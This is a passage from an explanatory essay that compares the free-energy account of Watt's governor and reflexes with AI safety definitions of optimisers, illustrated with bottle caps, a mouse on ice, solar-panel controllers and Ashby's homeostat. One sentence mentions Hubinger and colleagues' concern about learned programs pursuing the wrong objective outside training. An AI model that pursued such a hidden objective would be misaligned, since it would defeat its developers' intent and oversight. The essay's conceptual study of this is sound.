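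Yet the two functions rank momentary states differently. Leaving effort aside, a trolley at rest one metre from its mark has a cost of 1 under either function. If it is at the same distance but moving back towards the mark at half a metre a second, its cost is 1.5 under the first function and 0.5 under the second. Nobody could tell from the trolley's movements which function is right.

Researchers who infer costs from behaviour usually assume most of the cost function in advance. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020), for example, considers a controller that must follow a given curve without using impractical inputs. The cost is a distance from the curve plus a weighted penalty on the input, and only the weight is unknown.

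### A governor that makes predictions

According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, brains and other living things minimise a cost called variational free energy. In simple cases, this is a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. An organism can reduce these errors by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. Active inference is the version of the theory that includes action.

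Baltieri and colleagues applied active inference to Watt's governor, van Gelder's example of control without representation. Their derivation has five steps:

1. Give the governor a generative model, meaning a set of assumptions about what produces its signals. Here the angle θ that it "observes" is a hidden state plus noise, and the hidden state returns to a value θ₀ at a rate α.
2. Write the free energy as F = ½[π₁(θ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − θ₀))²] plus a constant. μ is the governor's estimate of the hidden state, and π₁ and π₂ measure its confidence in its observations and in its model.
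3. Make α very large. The estimate then stays at θ₀ whatever the arms do, which leaves only the error θ − θ₀.
4. Let action a reduce F by steepest descent, so that a′ is proportional to −(θ − θ₀).
5. Choose the constants so that this matches the standard equation for the engine's speed.

On this reading, the governor expects its arms to be at θ₀ and acts to bring them there. But θ₀ depends on the load, so the governor "expects" something different whenever someone connects another loom. Weinberger found the same difficulty with the governor's desired speed. Step 5 also turns the governor's action into the engine's speed. Baltieri and colleagues remark that one might just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

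The free energy F in this account also does not always fall as the real machine runs. If the engine is too fast but the arms are still at θ₀, F is at its minimum, and it rises as the arms swing outward. This does not happen in the derivation because the arms' delay is ignored.

Baltieri and colleagues call it a category mistake to look for the generative model inside the governor, because the model's noise terms and large α express an observer's uncertainty and assumptions. They compare this mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves, and they don't claim that a steam engine has beliefs. They warn that virtually any system may have a description in terms of prediction errors, in which case the description would explain little about thinking. They still value the mathematics as a common language for control theory, psychology and neuroscience.

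An earlier commentary, *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019), argued that such a model can be a compact description of how an organism's actions and sensations are related, and needn't be an accurate picture of the world.

### Reflexes without a loss function

Active inference gives reflexes a more specific role. In *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (Perrinet, Adams and Friston, 2016), the brain sends predictions of sensory input, and reflex arcs make those predictions come true. Action a changes at the rate a′ = −∂F/∂a, where F is free energy.

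On this account, when a waiter holds a tray, the brain predicts a length μ for the muscle and the spindles measure its actual length s. If F = ½π(s − μ)², the reflex reduces F by contracting the muscle when it is longer than predicted. To raise the tray, the brain predicts a shorter muscle. The account fits this reflex, whose set length the brain can adjust, better than it fits the withdrawal reflex, which has no target position.

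Perrinet and colleagues say that their scheme, unlike conventional optimal control, needs no separate loss function to guide action, because prior beliefs specify the desired movements. However, such a belief can play the same role as a cost. A penalty qx² corresponds to a belief that x is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/(2q), since the negative logarithm of that density is qx² plus a constant. More generally, a penalty c(x) corresponds to a probability proportional to e^(−c(x)), provided e^(−c(x)) has a finite total over all x. So a modeller who can choose any belief has about as much freedom as one who can choose any cost.

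### The charge of emptiness

Defenders of the free-energy principle have answered this charge in two main ways. One is to state exactly when the description applies. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) writes that the principle began as a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations. His thesis considers systems that settle into a steady statistical pattern and have a Markov blanket, which is a boundary between inside and outside such that, once its state is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. He gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which an observer can read the internal states of such a system as inferring the external ones.

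These conditions limit which systems the inference reading applies to. They give less support for saying that a system has goals, because Da Costa defines a system's preferred states by the steady pattern it returns to. By that definition, a bath's usual depth might count as its preferred state. He later adds constraints meant to fit biological systems more closely. For example, the environment cannot directly influence the states through which the organism acts.

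The other answer is that only some descriptions belong to the observer. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) distinguish between being a model and having one. Watt's governor is a model of its engine to an outside observer, whereas a brain that uses predictions to interpret its senses is better described as having a model. They treat the difference as a matter of degree. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy discuss a similar problem in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*. The idea that cognition evolved to coordinate behaviour with a changing environment can be read so liberally that even bacteria count as cognitive.

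Seth and colleagues propose that we may say a system has a model if this leads to testable predictions we would not otherwise have made. The governor fails this test because Baltieri and colleagues chose their constants to reproduce an equation that engineers already had. Eye movements are a better candidate. According to Perrinet and colleagues, human eyes take at least 100 milliseconds to respond to an unpredictable movement, but when a target swings like a pendulum, they follow it with little noticeable delay after one or two swings. If a loom drew extra power once a second, Watt's governor would respond late every time, however long this continued.

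## What distinguishes an optimiser from a regulator?

A chess program, a brick and even a governor that responds late to every disturbance all minimise some objective function, if the class of allowed functions is wide enough. Yet most people would call the chess program an optimiser, would not call the brick one, and would hesitate over the governor. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have proposed several definitions to settle such cases, but the definitions often disagree, even about a system as simple as a ball in a bowl.

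### Why good results are not enough

On one simple definition, a system optimises some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random instead. Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, argues that definitions of this kind include things that aren't optimisers.

A bottle's lid stops the water from spilling or evaporating, so by this definition the lid optimises the amount of water in the bottle. But Filan says the lid is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. He admits the example isn't very compelling, because Yudkowsky counts something as an optimiser only if calling it one shortens its description, which already excludes lids.

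His second example is his own liver. It is too complicated to describe briefly, and if it failed or behaved at random, he could not earn money. Given how the rest of his body works, his liver could do hardly anything that would make him much richer. It therefore passes as an excellent optimiser of his bank balance, although its function is to detoxify his blood and make proteins.

The comparison can also miss an optimiser. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes him playing Go and choosing moves that make a win more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. His side would be more likely to win without him, even though he is trying to win. A commenter replied that if he truly wanted his side to win, he should have let Shin play. But he doesn't know Shin is there,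 and what a person is aiming at shouldn't depend on facts that can't affect his choices.

Filan wants a definition that people could apply to a program's code, because running a program to find out whether it optimises may be dangerous. That requirement also counts against definitions based on prediction. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Optimization*, calls optimisation a way of viewing a process that we adopt when supposing a target makes the outcome easy to predict. For example, anyone who plays Magnus Carlsen at chess can predict that Carlsen will win. But someone who has a chess program's code can calculate its moves without supposing any target, so the program would be an optimiser for its opponent but not for the person with the code.

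In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet developed a definition based on a system's mechanism that avoids his counterexamples.

### Search for a high score

Hubinger and colleagues discussed the bottle cap example and defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches for options that score highly on an explicit objective. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through settings of a program's parameters, and planning algorithms because they search through plans. A network that labels photographs generally does not qualify because, once trained, it only turns pixels into a label, even though its training searched for settings that gave few errors.

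Their worry about programs that pursue the wrong objective outside training depends on search producing a coherent objective. They admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such an objective.

Some programs optimise without searching. To minimise x² − 6x + 10, a program can calculate the slope, 2x − 6, and solve 2x − 6 = 0 to get x = 3. This solves an optimisation problem in the textbook sense without considering any other value of x. Counting algebra as search would make "search" a much broader term.

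### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, thinks this definition covers only selection, one of two things people mean by an optimiser. A selection process produces candidates, evaluates each one, and outputs one of them. It can try any candidate at any time, trying one doesn't change the quality of the others, and only the final output matters.

A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it flies a single path and can't go back to try another. Each adjustment affects what the missile can do next.

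The difference between an optimiser and a regulator matters for Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation in bits. If a program tests 1,024 antenna designs and outputs the best, it scores 10 bits. To score a guided missile, one has to imagine paths it never flew and decide how likely each would have been.

In Demski's examples, a bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators, while a thermostat has both and corrects deviations. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, but no part of it obviously records a target. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world, but it probably steers by formula without comparing plans. A chess program is a control process because it has to play one game in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by selection, comparing possible moves before it plays one.

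Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. Plants and missiles are therefore the hardest cases for a definition that requires search, since they reach difficult goals in changing conditions without searching.

He has no precise definition of his own, and he finds exceptions to the ones he tries:

- Selection might require perfect feedback on every candidate. But stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network on small random samples of data, gets only noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
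- In control, earlier choices might have to change later options. But a gambler who chooses among slot machines with fixed odds always has the same options, and Demski still calls this control because the gambler really wins or loses money on each try.
- Only the end result might count in selection, while every step counts in control. Demski likes this version best, but natural selection doesn't fit it. He is sure that it is selection, although it goes on continuously and has no final output.

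Demski declines to reserve the word "optimisation" for either selection or control. He suggests that they may be two ways of analysing the same system, and a system can succeed under one analysis and fail under the other. Suppose a route planner with an old map compares thousands of routes and picks the shortest, which crosses a bridge that no longer exists. It has found the best route on its map, but the driver cannot cross the river. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that search takes place within a model of the world. If the model is wrong, a system may search well without optimising anything outside itself.

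### Reaching a small target

Under Alex Flint's 2020 definition, a system optimises if it tends to move towards a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. The definition requires neither search nor scores. The system includes everything involved, so builders, bricks and a building site together form an optimising system, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it up again the next day. Billiard balls in motion don't form one, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

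Flint's definition doesn't require anyone to say which part of a system does the optimising. A tree meets it because it can grow again from a stump, even though it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Flint treats the liver in Filan's example as a necessary part of a larger system that makes money, and thinks there is no answer to whether the liver itself is an optimiser. The bottle cap doesn't meet the definition, because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back a spilt drop, so nothing moves from a larger set of configurations to a smaller one.

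A ball in a bowl passes the test, and Flint accepts this because he regards optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball returns to the bottom after a push, but a strip of wood in its path would stop it. A robot instructed to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the strip, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. A commenter on Filan's post similarly contrasted an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that has manufacturing arms and would stay on its bottle even against determined opponents.

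The definition requires a small target but doesn't specify how small. Measuring the reduction in bits doesn't help, because a program that sets a gigabyte of memory to zero would score eight billion bits, while picking out one of Shannon's 10⁴³ chess positions would score only 143 bits. A metal bar whose temperature evens out also meets the definition. Ignoring some variables can exclude such cases, but whether a system counts as an optimiser then depends on the observer's choice, as MEG scores do.

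A basin can also be smaller than it looks. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds √2 by starting at x = 1 and repeatedly moving x a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone changes x to 5 while the program is running, it still ends at √2, but changing x to −1 makes it end at −√2. With Flint's step size, changing x to 100 makes each step overshoot further than the last, until the numbers are too large for the computer to represent.

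Some goals have no target set. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible can always imagine a higher speed, so a function that tends to rise describes her more naturally. The program that solved 2x − 6 = 0 is an awkward case for a different reason. It has no running estimate to disturb.

### Changing the target

Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give a system a new target without stopping it from optimising, a property he calls retargetability. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory can make it carry the ball somewhere else just as reliably. Without the robot, one would have to reshape the bowl to change where the ball ends up. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

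Retargetability does little to separate optimisers from regulators, since hardly anything is easier to redirect than a thermostat with a dial. Even a steel ball on a table is retargetable if a magnet underneath determines where it comes to rest, because moving the magnet moves the target. If a system is easy to redirect, though, its goal probably has a definite location, such as the scoring formula in Shannon's chess machine or the hanging weight in Jenkin's governor.

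### What if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) doubt that retargetability can show which part of a system is the agent, because changing almost any part changes the outcome. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water perfectly is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

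The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It can try to go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left. If the mouse slipped the wrong way three-quarters of the time, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew about the change would try to go left. It must have a chance to find out, for example through repeated trials.

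Suppose the experimenters now give the mouse cheese at random, wherever it goes. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that identifies decisions and goals among a set of variables. They prove that it gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally and breaks ties in a fixed way. They also assume that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot assistant have the same goal, the algorithm labels them a single agent.

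Unlike Orseau's comparison of description lengths, the test can be applied to a single choice between left and right. Such a choice is too short for any description to compress, but experimenters can still see whether it changes.

A thermostat fails the test because, to use Levine's example, it can't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They draw the same distinction for most programs trained by reward, because the training process adapts when the effects of the program's actions change but the finished program generally doesn't.

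The neurobiologist Roger Sperry did a comparable experiment on rats in the early 1940s. He crossed the nerves to opposing muscles in their hind legs, so that signals that used to lift the foot now pushed it down. The rats didn't learn to correct the reversed movements. This suggests that simple reflexes fail the test too, although natural selection would presumably favour different connections if the signals' effects changed for many generations.

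Including the creation process makes the bottle cap qualify again, because the factory would have made wider caps for wider bottles. The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its goal. Some learning programs have one part that estimates the reward from each action and another that picks the action with the highest estimate. Such a program looks like two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables.

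### Seven systems compared

The table applies these criteria to seven systems. "Stated" marks the verdicts the researchers give. The others follow from the researchers' definitions, applied to each system but not to the process that created it.

| System | Searches with an explicit objective | Selection or control | Moves to a small target | Easy to redirect | Adapts if its effects change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
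| Ball in a bowl | No | Neither | Yes (stated) | No (stated) | No |
| Bottle cap | No (stated) | Neither | No (stated) | No | No |
| Withdrawal reflex | No | Control | Doubtful | No | No |
| Governor | No | Control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural selection | Loosely (stated) | Selection (stated) | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Yes (stated) | Selection (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes | Yes |
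| Chess program | Yes | Control that uses selection (stated) | Yes, against weaker players | Yes | Yes, if it has the new rules |

The withdrawal reflex is a doubtful optimiser under Flint's definition because its target is large, since the hand can end up anywhere except on the stove. The reflex also protects the hand without predicting a burn. *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour that follows predictions of an outcome from behaviour that selection has shaped to achieve it. According to the essay, all systems that act on predictions emerged from selection.

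Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an optimiser only by analogy, and they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Their definition, taken strictly, excludes natural selection because no part of a population contains a fitness function and uses it to compare variants. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* starts from the same definition and urges more care in comparing evolution with the development of AI. Under Flint's definition, the answer depends on the population. The population with one gene and constant fitness qualifies because it returns to the same allele frequency after a disturbance. The lizards never settle on one mixture of colours, so they qualify only if the whole cycle counts as the target.

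Only the search and adaptation columns clearly separate the governor from the chess program. Their entries are also nearly the same for all seven systems, so showing how search differs from adaptation requires less familiar machines.

### A controller that looks for the best setting

A solar panel produces the most power at a particular voltage, which changes with the light and the temperature. A regulator can hold the panel at 30 volts, but it can't determine whether 30 volts is best. An extremum-seeking controller searches for the best voltage by repeatedly making small changes and moving in the direction that gives more power. Charles Stark Draper and Yao Tzu Li described a controller of this kind for internal combustion engines in 1951.

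Suppose the panel's power in watts at v volts is

P(v) = 200 − 2(v − 30)².

The controller applies v = m + a sin ωt, a wobble of size a around a middle value m. It multiplies the measured power by sin ωt and averages the result over a full wobble:

average of P sin ωt = (a/2)P′(m) = 2a(30 − m).

If m is 26 and a is 1, the average is 8, which means that power rises with voltage, so the controller raises m. If m is 34, the average is −8 and the controller lowers m. It stops at 30, where the average is zero, without being given the formula for P. The wobble reduces power by 1 watt on average. If a change in the weather moves the peak to 28 volts, the controller lowers m to 28, while a regulator that stays at 30 volts loses 8 watts.

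Each kind of controller also fits the description of the other. The extremum-seeking controller regulates the slope of P, which it holds at zero, and a governor that holds an engine at speed s maximises −(speed − s)². The practical difference is that the governor needs only one reading to choose a direction, because an engine running above its set speed needs less steam. The extremum-seeking controller has to try another voltage to find out which way to go, because a panel producing 168 watts could be at 26 volts or at 34.

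The wobble also lets the controller pass the causal test without help from its designers. If someone reverses the voltage knob, so that turning it up lowers the voltage, the controller still finds which direction gives more power. A governor with a reversed valve, by contrast, would let in more steam whenever the engine ran too fast.

But the controller passes the test only if we treat the setting m as its policy. The rule for changing m is fixed, and it fails under some conditions. For example, if the power lagged the voltage by half a wobble cycle, the controller would get the sign of every slope wrong and move away from the peak.

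It is less clear whether the controller searches. It tests nearby voltages and moves towards better ones, much as gradient descent does. But it runs these tests on the real panel and loses some power at every poor voltage, as the gambler loses coins. In Demski's terms, that makes it a control process. It has no formula for power and relies on a meter reading. If a measured score counts as an explicit objective, the controller is a simple optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Like the hill-climbing program, it may stop at a local peak, which is a practical problem because a partly shaded panel can have several such peaks.

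### A regulator that rewires itself

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine he called the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. The position of each magnet controlled a current that pushed all four magnets one way or the other. With some connections the magnets settled near the centre, and with others they swung out to their limits.

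When a magnet went too far from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped to the next of 25 positions, which gave the unit a new set of randomly chosen connections. The switches kept stepping until all four magnets stayed near the centre. The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations of positions.

In a single unit, let x be the magnet's distance from the centre and w the strength of its connection, and suppose that x′ = wx. Any negative w brings the magnet back to the centre. If someone reverses the wire, the rule becomes x′ = −wx, and the old w drives the magnet outward. Once the magnet passes the limit, the switch steps through new values of w until it reaches a positive one. When Ashby reversed a connection on the real machine, the switches reached a new arrangement that worked. The homeostat can therefore adapt when the effects of its actions change, which a governor can't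 do.

The homeostat also tests candidates against a criterion, but they can only pass or fail. It keeps the first arrangement that works and never compares two successes. This resembles what Demski calls a filter, the most basic kind of selection, which accepts some candidates and rejects others. But the homeostat has to undergo each failure, with its magnets swinging out of range, so it is also a control process. A generous reading of the search definition would include the homeostat, because pass or fail is a score with two values.

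Blind search of this kind becomes slow in larger machines. If ten units each had an even chance of finding a good setting on each try, and all ten had to succeed on the same try, the machine would need 1,024 tries on average. If each unit could keep a good setting while the others went on trying, it would need about five. Ashby later argued that large adaptive systems need parts that can settle separately.

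Once all four of the homeostat's magnets are steady, its switches stop. Someone who opened it then would find fixed connections that correct small deviations, as a governor does. The search starts again only after a disturbance too large for those connections to correct.
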